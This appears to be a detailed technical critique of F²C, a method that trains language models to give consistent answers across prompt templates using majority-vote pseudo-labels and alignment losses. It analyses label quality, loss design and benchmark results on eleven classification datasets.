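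Five Story Cloze templates are then equivalent to about 1.9 independent votes. Independent templates of that accuracy would produce a correct majority 97.5% of the time, while Zhang's model with ρ = 0.41 predicts 88%. Hejabi and colleagues scored the majority labels on a separate set of Story Cloze questions and got an F1 of 89.2, which is much closer to the prediction for correlated templates. The Winogrande results don't show which prediction is better, because the templates there are barely better than chance. Independent templates would give 58% and correlated ones 55%, and the observed F1 is 57.6.

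Models make correlated errors even when they come from different developers. Kohli gave 1,000 entailment questions to nine models from seven families and found an average error correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine votes equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. The majority was right on 72.0% of the questions, while nine independent voters with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine models agreed on 319 questions and were right on 90.9% of them. On the other 681, the majority was right about 63% of the time.

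Agreement is therefore evidence of correctness, but much weaker evidence than the jury theorem suggests, because nine independent voters this accurate would almost never all agree on a wrong answer. Some of the errors Kohli reports may also be defensible readings, because the correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators chose, and a third of the questions were drawn from those the annotators disagreed on most.

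### Whether errors scatter

When a task has two labels, errors cannot be split among different wrong answers, because there is only one. Six of F²C's eleven datasets have two labels, so for those the argument for trusting the majority answer depends entirely on the templates producing the right label more often than the wrong one.

When a question has more than two options, the spread of errors across the wrong options can matter more than accuracy. Suppose a model answers a four-option question using 15 independent templates, is right 40% of the time with each, and divides its errors evenly over the three wrong options. A strict majority forms on only 23% of such questions, but when it forms, it is right 94% of the time. If all the errors go to a single wrong option instead, a strict majority always forms and is right 21% of the time.

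Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, found both patterns when they varied the prompts of 16 older open models. On TruthfulQA, most errors stayed the same across prompts. GPT-NeoX-20B averaged 20.1% accuracy there and changed its answer on only 22.9% of the questions, so it gave the same wrong answer every time on at least 57% of them. On the medical benchmark Med-HALT, its accuracy was 29.0% and it changed its answer on 52.3% of the questions, so only 19% of them must have had the same wrong answer every time.

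A majority vote would therefore produce many wrong labels on TruthfulQA's common misconceptions, while on Med-HALT much of the error would show up as disagreement among the answers. This difference may be partly due to the prompts, because Ganesh and colleagues shuffled the worked examples for TruthfulQA and the answer options for Med-HALT.

They also tested four standard measures of a model's uncertainty. On TruthfulQA, all four separated stable answers from unstable ones, but none reliably separated correct answers from incorrect ones, so a majority answer can be wrong even when the model appears confident in it.

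Different models can also make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a multiple-choice question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model at 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

### From voting on answers to training on votes

Using several phrasings to label data predates current chat models. In pattern-exploiting training (2021), Schick and Schütze fine-tuned a separate model for each phrasing on a few labelled examples, used the models together to label a larger unlabelled set, and trained a final classifier on the result. Unlike F²C's losses, their method needed some correct labels to start from.

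Sahu, Cogswell and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Large Language Models with Conceptual Consistency*, combined five ways of asking a yes/no question with seven pairs of answer words, such as "Yes/No" and "True/False". Their procedure, which they call majority-vote-style, takes the single combination of question and answer with the highest probability under the model instead of counting votes, so one phrasing that gives an answer very high probability can decide the outcome.

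Self-consistency decoding, from Wang and colleagues in 2023, has the model answer one prompt several times, with some randomness, and takes the most common final answer. Huang and colleagues used these votes for training in the same year. As Hejabi and colleagues describe it, they sampled several written solutions to each unlabelled question, kept those that reached the majority answer, rewrote each in four formats and trained the model on them. This raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by up to 7.7%. A later method, *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, trains a model to prefer its consistent answers over its inconsistent ones, and performs nearly as well as training with correct answers on mathematics problems.

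F²C's method of voting across prompt variations comes from Salinas and Morstatter's *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024). They ran ChatGPT (a GPT-3.5 model) and three Llama 2 models on eleven tasks, nearly all of them classification, and compared each variation's accuracy with that of a majority vote. The results for ChatGPT were as follows:

| Prompts that vote | Average single prompt | Best single prompt | Majority vote |
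|---|---|---|---|
| Seven output formats (such as JSON, XML or none) | 76.3% | 79.6% | 79.9% |
| Seven small changes (such as an added space or greeting) | 78.2% | 78.5% | 78.7% |

Voting across formats gained 3.6 points over the average format, while voting across small changes to the prompt gained half a point. This is roughly what to expect from correlated votes, since a prompt with an extra space mostly repeats the original prompt's vote. The formats also differ more in quality, so part of their larger gain comes from outvoting the bad ones. In both cases the vote barely beat the best single prompt, but it is still useful to someone who has no labels and so cannot tell which prompt is best.

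Bad prompts can also outvote good ones. Salinas and Morstatter tried four "jailbreaks", prompts meant to get around a model's safety training, and two of them made ChatGPT refuse about 90% of the time. The majority vote over all four scored 51.3%, while the best single jailbreak scored 67.1%.

More varied prompts do not always help. In *Model Capability Dominates*, Nitarach (2026) had the open model gpt-oss-120b attempt each of 50 olympiad-level problems eight times and chose the final answers by vote. With one prompt for all attempts, the model solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs. With the attempts spread over four solution strategies, it solved 40, 40 and 38 in three configurations, well within the single-prompt range of 34 to 42. Nitarach attributes the lack of improvement to random sampling, which already varies the attempts, and to the alternative prompts, which were individually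 weaker. This result is weak evidence about F²C, which scores fixed answers without sampling, so wording is its only source of variation.

### The quality of F²C's labels

Hejabi and colleagues checked the untrained Qwen model's majority labels against the correct answers on 7,851 validation questions. A strict majority agreed on an answer for 7,372 of them (93.9%). Those labels had an average F1 of 59.5, with each dataset weighted by its number of questions with a majority. The last column of the table shows the mean F1 of single templates on the separate evaluation questions.

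| Dataset | Templates | Labels | Strict majority (%) | F1 of majority labels | F1 of single templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 8 | 2 | 97.0 | 92.78 | 81.73 |
| Story Cloze | 5 | 2 | 100.0 | 89.18 | 85.35 |
| RTE | 10 | 2 | 97.0 | 83.10 | 77.90 |
| ANLI R2 | 15 | 3 | 92.6 | 69.33 | 32.31 |
| ANLI R1 | 15 | 3 | 93.0 | 66.89 | 39.23 |
| ANLI R3 | 15 | 3 | 91.6 | 59.34 | 31.02 |
| Winogrande | 5 | 2 | 100.0 | 57.60 | 54.43 |
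| WSC | 10 | 2 | 91.6 | 38.71 | 42.39 |
| HellaSwag | 4 | 4 | 67.7 | 37.83 | 35.43 |
| CB | 15 | 3 | 78.6 | 35.82 | 31.70 |
| WiC | 10 | 2 | 99.6 | 1.20 | 11.45 |

Majority-vote labels are reliable where single templates are already accurate. On COPA, Story Cloze and RTE, the model is usually right, and voting removes some of the remaining errors. On seven of the eleven datasets, single templates score below 50, so we have no reason to assume a typical template is right more often than wrong.

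In the ANLI rows, most of the 37-point gain on the second round probably has a cause other than voting. The validation questions come from the datasets' training splits, and the model may find those questions easier, perhaps because it saw some of them during its original training. The difference between the last two columns therefore does not measure the benefit of voting. Using easier questions does not make the label scores wrong, because F²C trains on questions from the same splits and its labels there should be about as good.

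HellaSwag is the clearest case of wrong answers failing to scatter. Wrong answers could spread over three options, and a strict majority requires three of the four templates to agree, which a third of the questions fail to reach. Yet the labels on the rest score only 37.83, so the templates must often agree on the same wrong continuation. Even so, Qwen's F1 rises most on HellaSwag after training, so label quality alone does not predict the benefit.

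### WiC, where a near-perfect majority is useless

On WiC, 99.6% of the questions have a strict majority, and the labels have an F1 of 1.20. F1 here measures only how well the labels identify "same sense" answers, so the low score does not mean that 99% of the labels are wrong.

The *WiC* dataset (Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2018) is balanced, so "same sense" should be correct for about 498 of the 996 questions with a majority. An F1 of 1.20 out of 100 fits a majority that chose "same sense" three times and was right each time, since 2 × 3 / (3 + 498) = 0.012. The other 993 labels would be "different sense", and about half of them would be right, so the labels are about as accurate as a coin toss. Human annotators answered 80% of the questions correctly without a dictionary, so the questions are answerable.

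Voting made the bias against "same sense" stronger. Single templates average an F1 of 11.45, so at least some of them occasionally give that answer. If each of the ten templates gave it 10% of the time, independently, a strict majority would choose it only about once in 7,000 questions. On the half of the dataset where "same sense" is correct, each template is right much less than half the time, so the vote is nearly always wrong. The vote is nearly always right on the rest, which brings average accuracy to 50%. The jury theorem predicts both effects, since voting amplifies whichever answer each template usually gives.

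Training on these labels pushes the model to answer "different sense" regardless of the question, which is another way for it to collapse. Someone without the correct answers could still detect this by counting how often each label wins the vote. A ratio of three to 993 is a clear warning unless there is good reason to expect such a skew. Sahu and colleagues guarded against a similar bias in small models, which tended to say "yes", by pairing each question whose answer is "yes" with one whose answer is "no". Neither method would catch the errors on Winogrande if they are spread evenly over the two labels.

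### What the strict-majority rule can and cannot filter

F²C skips every question on which no answer gets votes from more than half of the templates. This removes cases in which the model seems to be guessing among several options, which is useful when errors are spread across different answers. How many questions it removes depends on the number of templates and labels. With two labels and five templates, as on Story Cloze and Winogrande, one label always has at least three votes, so the rule removes nothing. With two labels and ten templates, it removes only exact ties.

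The rule also treats a bare majority the same as a unanimous vote. On ANLI, eight of 15 votes are enough to set the label, and if those eight are wrong, up to seven correct templates are given the wrong training target. Hejabi and colleagues do not report label quality by size of majority, so it is unclear how much a stricter threshold would help. No threshold could remove an error that all the templates share, and the results on WiC suggest that such errors can dominate a dataset.

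Training skips questions that have no majority answer, so the model learns nothing directly from the questions on which wording matters most. Only 6.1% of the validation questions lack a majority overall, but the share is 21.4% on CB and 32.3% on HellaSwag. Hejabi and colleagues acknowledge that skipping these questions can bias training towards easier examples, and that the majority may be wrong on small or unbalanced datasets.

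Hand-labelling a small sample before training would settle most of these doubts. Labelling 100 questions is enough to estimate the accuracy of the majority labels to within about ten percentage points, which would distinguish their accuracy on COPA from their accuracy on WiC. Hejabi and colleagues would have needed no extra labels to do this for F²C, because they already used labelled validation questions to choose which checkpoint to keep.

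## Consensus cross-entropy and the alignment losses, step by step

A majority vote gives each question a single target answer. Consensus cross-entropy (CCE) trains the model to give that answer under every template. F²C adds losses that compare the templates' output distributions with each other.

### Consensus cross-entropy

Hejabi and colleagues count the votes n(i, c) on each question i. If one label has a strict majority of the V votes, it becomes the pseudo-label, written ĉ below. The loss on the question is then

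L_CCE(i) = λ × (1/V) × Σᵥ ℓ(i, v)

where ℓ(i, v) is the negative log-likelihood of the majority answer under template v, and λ sets the strength of the loss. Each template has its own words for the answer, so the loss raises the probability of "Yes" under a yes/no template and of "True" under a true/false one. A question without a strict majority has a loss of zero. The training objective is the average over all questions, including the zeros.

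With a human label in place of ĉ, this would be ordinary supervised training on several templates. The formula doesn't compare templates with one another, but minimizing the loss can still raise agreement because all the templates have the same target, and the loss is lowest when each gives that target a probability of 1.

The templates reach full agreement well before that point. Suppose there are five templates and every answer is a single token. An answer with a probability above 0.5 always wins its template's vote, and a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of −log 0.5 = 0.69. If the average of ℓ over the five templates is below 0.69/5 = 0.14, each template's loss is below 0.69, so all five vote for the majority answer.

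CCE also produces the largest gradients on the templates that disagree with the majority. For a single-token answer with probability p, the gradient on the token's score before the softmax has size 1 − p. That size is 0.05 for a template that gives the majority answer a probability of 0.95, and 0.90, or 18 times as large, for a template that gives it 0.10.

In the earlier example, where three templates give "follows" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, swarm distillation pulls all three towards 0.6. The CCE loss is lowest when all three probabilities are 1.

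Hejabi and colleagues add further losses because CCE treats each template separately, so it does not guarantee that their distributions match. Until the loss reaches its minimum, one template may give the majority answer a probability of 0.55 and another 0.99. CCE also does not depend on how each template divides the remaining probability among other words.

The vote uses the average log-probability per token, but the definition of ℓ leaves unclear whether the loss is also an average or a total over the answer's tokens. If it is a total, a template that asks for a ten-word continuation would usually have a much larger loss than one that asks for the letter "A", and would dominate the average over templates.

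### How F²C sorts the templates

For each question, F²C divides the templates into a confident set, whose average prediction serves as a target, and a remainder, which training moves towards that target. As before, LL(v, c) is the average log-probability per token of the answer for label c under template v. The algorithm has six steps:

1. If no label has a strict majority, skip the question.
2. For each template that votes for ĉ, compute its confidence margin, m(v) = LL(v, ĉ) − LL(v, c′), where c′ is the best-scoring other label.
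3. If every template votes for ĉ and the median margin is at least τ, put all the templates in the confident set and stop.
4. Otherwise, put the k majority voters with the widest margins in the confident set T, and all the other templates in the remainder S. The size k is a preset limit, reduced if necessary to leave at least one template in S.
5. Compute the gap Δ, which is the average of LL(v, ĉ) over T minus its average over S.
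6. Compute the weight w = f_min + (f_max − f_min) × σ(Δ/t), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the sigmoid function, which rises from 0 to 1.

A margin is the logarithm of a ratio, so a margin of 1.2 means that the majority answer's probability per token is e^1.2 ≈ 3.3 times that of its closest rival. Because step 3 uses the median, a vote can count as confident even if the margin is near zero for some templates. With τ = 1.2, for example, margins of 3.0, 2.5, 1.4, 0.1 and 0.1 pass the test because their median is 1.4.

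The remainder usually includes templates that already give the majority answer, so the alignment loss also acts on templates that agree with the vote but are less certain. On ANLI, a strict majority is at least eight of the 15 templates, but the confident set holds only four or five, so at least three templates that give the majority answer are left in the remainder. With the settings for the Qwen model, the same reasoning puts at least one such template in the remainder on every dataset except Story Cloze, where a 3-to-2 vote leaves only the two templates that gave the other answer.

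Steps 4 and 5 measure confidence differently. Suppose one template scores the majority answer at −3 and the other answer at −6, because both of its answer words are unusual, while another template scores them at −0.3 and −0.8. The first template enters the confident set ahead of the second because its margin is larger (3 against 0.5), although it gives the majority answer far less probability. Δ can then be negative, which lowers the weight w, but never below f_min, so training still pulls the second template towards the first.

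### The alignment losses and the three cases

Let q(v) be the model's probability distribution over its whole vocabulary under template v, at the place where the majority answer goes, and let q̄ be the average of q(v) over the confident set. F²C uses two alignment losses:

L_JSD = β × JSD of the distributions q(v) for v in T

L_KL = w × (1/|S|) × Σₛ KL(q(s) ‖ q̄), summed over the templates s in S

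The first brings the confident templates closer to each other, and the second brings the remainder closer to their average. The total loss depends on the vote:

| Vote on the question | Total loss |
|---|---|
| No strict majority | 0 |
| Unanimous, with a median margin of at least τ | L_CCE + L_JSD, with all templates in T |
| Any other strict majority | L_CCE + L_JSD + L_KL |

Swarm distillation in effect uses the average prediction across all templates as its target. F²C leaves out templates that disagree with the majority or agree with it by only a small margin, which usually makes the target sharper. But the margins affect only the alignment losses, and CCE applies at full strength to any strict majority, even when the margins are small.

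### One question worked through

Suppose five templates vote 4 to 1, with single-token answers, and the limit on the confident set is two. These invented scores give the four majority voters margins of 2.0, 1.2, 0.6 and 0.2:

| Template | Score of majority answer | Score of other answer | Margin | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.2 | −2.2 | 2.0 | Confident |
| B | −0.4 | −1.6 | 1.2 | Confident |
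| C | −0.7 | −1.3 | 0.6 | Remainder |
| D | −0.9 | −1.1 | 0.2 | Remainder |
| E | −1.7 | −0.5 | – | Remainder |

Four out of five votes is a strict majority but not unanimous, so the third case applies. A and B have the widest margins and form the confident set. The remainder is E, which disagrees with the majority, and two templates that already agree with A and B.

The majority answer's average score is −0.3 in the confident set and −1.1 in the remainder, so Δ = 0.8. With t = 2 and weight bounds of 0.05 and 0.30, which are F²C's settings for ANLI R2, the sigmoid gives σ(0.4) = 0.599 and

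w = 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.599 ≈ 0.20

The weight is not very sensitive to the gap. It would be 0.175 with no gap and 0.27 with a gap of 4, so the choice of bounds matters more than Δ.

We assume that all five templates use the same two answer words, and we treat the rest of the vocabulary as a single item. The target is the confident set's average, which gives the majority answer a probability of 0.74, whereas an average over all five templates would give it 0.51. The KL divergence from the target is 0.15 for C, 0.26 for D and 0.72 for E, with a mean of 0.38. The JSD between A and B is 0.015. The average negative log-likelihood of the majority answer over all five templates is 0.78.

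With the other ANLI R2 weights, λ = 1.5 and β = 0.30, the total is

1.5 × 0.78 + 0.30 × 0.015 + 0.20 × 0.38 ≈ 1.25

CCE accounts for 1.17 of this, and the two alignment losses together for about 6%.

If E switched sides with a margin of 0.1, the vote would be unanimous, but the median margin would be only 0.6. This is below the ANLI R2 threshold of 1.2, so the question would still fall under the third case.

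When all templates use the same answer words, CCE and both alignment losses are at their minimum if the model gives the majority answer a probability of 1 under every template. The alignment losses can therefore change only how the model approaches that point, which matters because training stops before the model gets there.

### The settings for each dataset

F²C has seven adjustable numbers, and Hejabi and colleagues set them separately for each dataset. They used these values for the Qwen model:

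| Dataset | Templates | λ | τ | Limit on confident set | f_min to f_max | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI R1 | 15 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 4 | 0.001–0.015 | 0.05 |
| ANLI R2 | 15 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 4 | 0.05–0.30 | 0.30 |
| ANLI R3 | 15 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 5 | 0.05–0.35 | 0.20 |
| CB | 15 | 1.0 | 9 | 7 | 0.01–0.10 | 0.01 |
| RTE | 10 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 3 | 0.05–0.35 | 0.35 |
| COPA | 8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2 | 0.005–0.05 | 0.05 |
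| HellaSwag | 4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.01–0.10 | 0.01 |
| Story Cloze | 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3 | 0.01–0.10 | 0.05 |
| Winogrande | 5 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 2 | 0.05–0.20 | 0.15 |
| WSC | 10 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 3 | 0.20–0.60 | 1.00 |
| WiC | 10 | 1.0 | 12 | 3 | 0.01–0.10 | 0.05 |

The seventh number, t, is 2.0 everywhere except on RTE (2.2) and COPA (3.0).

These settings make F²C behave differently across datasets. On ANLI R1, the KL weight is at most 0.015, so F²C is almost the same as CCE. On RTE, the KL weight can come close to the CCE weight. On WiC, a threshold of 12 requires the majority answer to be about 160,000 times as probable per token as its rival, so nearly all unanimous votes probably fall under the third case.

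Hejabi and colleagues tried only a small set of configurations by hand. For their second model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, they kept the same values except on WiC, where they lowered τ to 0.65, raised the limit on the confident set to seven and let the KL weight go up to 1.0. They give no rule for choosing these numbers without labelled questions. Zhou and colleagues tuned swarm distillation on one dataset and reused the settings on the rest, which is closer to the situation of a user without labels.

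### "Representation alignment" acts on the outputs

F²C's alignment losses compare probabilities over output tokens. Hejabi and colleagues call them "representation alignment", although in work on neural networks "representation" usually means a hidden state, the list of numbers that one layer passes to the next. Activation consistency training, a method from Irpan, Turner and colleagues, works on the model's internal activations instead.

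Training on internal states can change a model differently from training on outputs. In *two more methods for consistency training and some new ways*, three losses of the first kind led to similar internal representations, while training on outputs seemed to lead to a different solution.

Training on outputs changes hidden states as a side effect. Hejabi and colleagues took the final layer's hidden state just before the answer begins and compared it across each pair of templates for the same question, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two states point in the same direction. After F²C training, the similarity rose on ten of the eleven datasets, by 0.040 on average. More than a third of the total increase came from Winogrande, where the similarity rose from 0.805 to 0.975. On CB, it fell by 0.021.

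Hidden states could also become more similar because the model had stopped distinguishing between questions. To check for this, Hejabi and colleagues averaged each question's states over templates and grouped the questions by correct label. On RTE, the average distance from a question to the centre of its group fell from 0.022 to 0.018, while the distance between the two centres rose from 0.028 to 0.032. The three ANLI rounds showed the same pattern, with smaller changes in the distance between centres. The check is of little use on datasets such as HellaSwag, where a label gives only the position of the correct option.

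These results rule out a full collapse on RTE and ANLI, but they are weak evidence of a deeper change in the model. The output layer computes the next token's probabilities directly from this final hidden state, so training that makes outputs more similar should also make these states more similar. Measurements from earlier layers would be more informative. Hejabi and colleagues also report no hidden-state measurements for a model trained with CCE alone, so it is unclear whether the alignment losses contributed to the change.

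### Whether the confident set moves too

The KL loss can fall because the remainder moves towards the confident set, as intended, or because the confident set moves towards the remainder. Swarm distillation prevents the second by blocking the gradient through the teacher. Hejabi and colleagues explicitly treat the teachers as constants in their proof about swarm distillation, but they do not state whether F²C blocks the gradient through its own target, the confident set's average.

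For example, suppose there are only two possible answer words and the confident set gives the majority answer a probability of 0.9. The table lists the push each loss exerts on the log-odds of the majority answer, before weighting. A positive number means the probability rises.

| Remainder template's probability of the majority answer | CCE's push on that template | KL's push on that template | KL's push on the confident set, if nothing blocks it |
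|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | +0.95 | +0.24 | −0.85 |
| 0.30 | +0.70 | +0.64 | −0.60 |
| 0.60 | +0.40 | +0.43 | −0.30 |
| 0.80 | +0.20 | +0.13 | −0.10 |
| 0.95 | +0.05 | −0.04 | +0.05 |

The KL loss has little effect on a template that gives the consensus answer a low probability. At a probability of 0.05, its push is only a quarter of CCE's, because F²C puts the student distribution first in the divergence. Swarm distillation puts the teacher first, which would give a push of 0.85 on the same template. With F²C's order, the KL loss acts mainly on templates with intermediate probabilities, and CCE provides most of the push on those with low ones. The KL loss also makes a template slightly less certain if it is already more certain than the confident set.

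If the gradient weren't blocked, a template that strongly disagreed would pull the confident set down more than three times as hard as the confident set pulled it up, so F²C would undermine the templates it had selected as reliable.

CCE limits the damage. With the weights from the worked example, one dissenter at 0.05 exerts a total push of −0.057 on the two confident templates and CCE exerts +0.060, so they would stay about where they were until CCE had moved the dissenter. The dissenter's effect would be negligible on ANLI R1, where the KL weight is tiny, but could matter on WSC, where the weight is between 0.20 and 0.60.

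The same doubt applies to the weight w, which depends on the model's own scores. If gradients pass through w, the model can reduce its loss by shrinking the gap Δ, for example by lowering the confident set's scores. Hejabi and colleagues do not address this either. They have released their code, so anyone reimplementing the method should check both points there.

### Whether the votes change during training

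Hejabi and colleagues do not specify whether F²C takes the votes once, from the untrained model, or repeats them as training proceeds. The two versions would behave differently:

- **Votes taken once.** The pseudo-labels stay fixed, and CCE is ordinary training on a labelled dataset with some wrong labels. A model that gave the same answer to every question would have a high loss wherever the labels vary, so the loss itself discourages collapse. Questions without an initial majority never contribute.
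- **Votes repeated.** The labels follow the model. A question without a majority joins the training once enough templates agree on it, and a narrow majority can flip. But collapse now gives the lowest possible loss, because a model that always answers "no" also always votes "no".

Repeated votes would matter on HellaSwag, where about a third of the questions start without a strict majority. They could also let early mistakes spread, since each update makes the current majority answer more probable and the next vote more lopsided.

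Two pieces of evidence suggest that F²C repeats the vote during training. First, the margins and the gap Δ are meant to reflect the model's confidence, and they would soon be out of date if F²C computed them only once. Second, the trained model's F1 on HellaSwag is 70.28, while the untrained model's majority labels score only 37.83. A model can outperform the labels it learns from if their errors are irregular, or if training mostly teaches it to use the answer format, but such a large difference is easier to explain if the labels improved during training.

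Repeating the votes takes more computation. Each vote requires the model to score every label under every template, which means 45 answers per question on ANLI and 16 on HellaSwag. With fixed votes, CCE needs only the majority answer under each template, which means 15 answers on ANLI and four on HellaSwag. Training took between three and 23 hours per dataset, but without the number of passes through the data, this range is not enough to tell whether the votes were repeated.

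### When templates use different answer words

Some templates for the same dataset use different words for the same label. *Mind the instructions* (2023) lists the 15 ANLI templates in the public collection, including "Guaranteed Possible Impossible", "Always Sometimes Never" and "Claim True False Inconclusive". Templates for multiple-choice tasks can differ more. For Cosmos QA, a reading-comprehension dataset that is not among F²C's eleven, *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* includes some templates that expect a letter from A to D and others that expect the full text of the option.

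This isn't a problem for the vote, CCE or Zhou and colleagues' swarm distillation, because all three translate each label into the template's own words.

F²C's alignment losses seem to lack this translation. Hejabi and colleagues define q(v) as a distribution over the full vocabulary, so "Yes" and "True" are unrelated tokens. Suppose the confident set gives "Yes" a probability of 0.90 and "True" 0.001, and a true/false template in the remainder gives "True" 0.90 and "Yes" 0.001. Both spread the other 0.099 over other words in the same way. The two agree completely on the label, but their KL divergence is 6.1. Now suppose a yes/no template contradicts the confident set, with 0.4 on "Yes" and 0.6 on "No" against a target of 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is only 0.75, so the loss would penalize the difference in vocabulary about eight times as heavily as the real disagreement.

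Minimising this loss would pull the true/false template towards "Yes", while CCE pulls it towards "True". The outcome depends on the weights. If a template divides its probability between these two words and a fixed target puts 0.999 on "Yes", then with the ANLI R2 settings and w = 0.20, the two losses balance when "True" has a probability of about 0.71. With the ANLI R1 settings, "True" keeps more than 0.999 even at the maximum weight.

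F²C's own evaluation would probably not detect such an effect, because it scores a true/false template by comparing only "True" and "False". A template that lost 0.29 of probability to "Yes" would still vote for the same label, so its F1 and its agreement with the other templates would not change. If the model were allowed to write freely, it would sometimes answer a true-or-false question with "Yes", which a person would understand but a program that expects "True" or "False" might not.

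The confident set can also contain different answer words. Its average would then split the probability between, say, "Yes" and "True", and the JSD loss would pull each confident template towards the other's word. This pull is weaker, because the JSD between two distributions cannot exceed log 2 ≈ 0.69, whereas the KL divergence has no upper limit.

For answers of several tokens, Hejabi and colleagues "aggregate" the log-probabilities over the positions of the answer without specifying how. If they average the logarithms and then take the exponential, the result is not a probability distribution. For example, if the first token of a two-token answer has a probability of 0.8 at the first position and 0.001 at the second, this method gives it √(0.8 × 0.001) ≈ 0.03, and the values for the whole vocabulary add up to less than 1. The KL formula applied to such values no longer has its usual meaning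 and can even give a negative result. Averaging the probabilities themselves would avoid this.

The written description therefore implies a flaw, but the flaw may not affect the results. The code may restrict the comparison in a way the equations don't show. Hidden-state similarity between templates on ANLI also rose by at most 0.019 and stayed below 0.90, which suggests that the templates did not all switch to one shared answer word. But this measure could easily fail to detect a partial shift like the one calculated above.

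A simple fix is for the JSD and KL losses to compare π(v, c), the probabilities over labels, instead of distributions over the vocabulary. F²C already computes these probabilities to count the votes. With this change, "Yes" and "True" would count as the same answer, and templates that agree on the label with equal confidence would have zero alignment loss.

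## What the losses achieve on the datasets they were trained on

Hejabi and colleagues compare four versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on eleven English classification datasets: the untrained model, and the model after swarm distillation, CCE alone and F²C. They train a separate LoRA add-on for each dataset, using from 194 unlabelled questions (CB) to 10,000 (HellaSwag, Winogrande and the three ANLI rounds). They evaluate on different questions from the same dataset, but with the same 4 to 15 templates. They also compare the untrained model with F²C on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model of similar size from another developer.

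The table gives the Qwen results for seven datasets and the average over all eleven.

| Dataset | F1, untrained | F1, swarm | F1, CCE | F1, F²C | P_o, untrained | P_o, swarm | P_o, CCE | P_o, F²C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 35.43 | 34.92 | 67.64 | 70.28 | 50.89 | 50.97 | 72.42 | 76.97 |
| ANLI R1 | 39.23 | 38.77 | 58.68 | 58.43 | 52.29 | 50.91 | 78.96 | 78.85 |
| ANLI R2 | 32.31 | 32.06 | 39.42 | 39.58 | 52.80 | 50.63 | 70.58 | 67.64 |
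| Story Cloze | 85.35 | 84.69 | 96.22 | 96.32 | 85.24 | 85.23 | 97.05 | 97.32 |
| RTE | 77.90 | 78.34 | 81.26 | 81.55 | 85.08 | 86.94 | 91.71 | 93.40 |
| WSC | 42.39 | 46.06 | 41.43 | 41.68 | 74.29 | 68.58 | 75.91 | 75.23 |
| WiC | 11.45 | 14.57 | 9.72 | 9.99 | 85.00 | 90.73 | 87.16 | 87.01 |
| Average of all eleven | 47.54 | 48.94 | 55.90 | 56.48 | 66.87 | 66.49 | 78.55 | 78.49 |

On average, F²C raises agreement by 11.62 points and mean F1 by 8.94 points, and it lowers the σ of F1 by 3.29 points.

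### Most of the gain comes from the vote

CCE alone raises F1 by 8.36 points and lowers σ by 3.05, which is more than 90% of F²C's effect on each. It raises agreement by 11.68 points, slightly more than F²C does. This is disappointing because Hejabi and colleagues added the alignment losses to make the templates more consistent with each other.

The average change is near zero, but the changes on individual datasets are larger. Adding the alignment losses raises agreement by 4.55 points on HellaSwag and 1.69 on RTE, but lowers it by 2.94 on ANLI R2 and 3.67 on ANLI R3. The ANLI results fit the suspicion that these losses penalise templates for using different answer words. All three ANLI rounds use the same kinds of template, but agreement changes by only 0.11 points on R1, where the KL weight can reach 0.015, compared with 0.30 on R2 and 0.35 on R3. This is weak evidence, though, since F1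 on R3 also rises by 1.69 points.

Chance could also explain much of the difference between CCE and F²C. Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2026) report the spread of F1 across templates but not across repeated training runs, according to the *Responsible NLP Checklist* published with their paper. When Zhou and colleagues ran swarm distillation three times per dataset, the standard deviation of ensemble accuracy reached 1.1 points. The F1 scores of CCE and F²C differ by at most 1.1 points on nine of the eleven datasets. The exceptions are ANLI R3 and HellaSwag, where F²C leads by 2.64 points.

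F²C also has seven settings to tune for each dataset, while CCE has only the loss weight λ, so some of F²C's small lead may come from the extra tuning. CCE is the more sensible starting point for practitioners because it is simpler and performs nearly as well.

### How uneven the gains are

F1 rises by 34.85 points on HellaSwag and 19.20 points on ANLI R1. These two datasets account for 55% of the summed improvement, and the other nine gain an average of 4.9 points. The median gain is 7.27 points, on ANLI R2.

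On WSC, F1 falls by 0.71 points and agreement rises by 0.94. On WiC, F1 falls by 1.46 and agreement rises by 2.01. On CB, F1 is practically unchanged and agreement rises by 3.53. Majority labels are least reliable on these datasets, so it is unsurprising that following the majority does not make the model more accurate. The WSC and CB evaluation sets have only 95 and 56 questions, so small changes on them mean little.

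The results on RTE and COPA are closer to what one would expect from majority voting. After training, the model's average F1 with a single template is 81.55 on RTE and 90.84 on COPA, just below the scores of the untrained model's majority labels (83.10 and 92.78). The trained and untrained scores come from different questions, but they suggest that training gives a single prompt most of the benefit of a vote. Asking the untrained model each question under every template (ten for RTE, eight for COPA) and taking a vote would probably give similar answers. That would multiply the computation needed for every answer, which is the best argument for training on these datasets. Hejabi and colleagues do not report how well voting without training does on the evaluation questions.

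### The second model

On Llama, F²C raises agreement by an average of 14.21 points and F1 by 7.98, and lowers σ by 2.98. F1 rises on nine datasets and agreement on ten. Hejabi and colleagues did not train Llama with CCE alone or with swarm distillation, so it is unknown how much the alignment losses contribute for this model.

| Dataset | F1 before | F1 after | σ before | σ after | P_o before | P_o after |
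|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story Cloze | 65.02 | 94.20 | 7.64 | 0.56 | 80.72 | 96.12 |
| HellaSwag | 24.16 | 39.64 | 7.40 | 3.40 | 52.28 | 59.17 |
| Winogrande | 52.23 | 66.75 | 3.60 | 0.15 | 80.90 | 98.91 |
| WSC | 44.74 | 54.58 | 8.76 | 1.96 | 52.26 | 88.80 |
| ANLI R1 | 32.28 | 36.36 | 8.56 | 3.87 | 48.08 | 73.51 |
| RTE | 69.41 | 68.80 | 3.48 | 3.80 | 77.46 | 75.82 |
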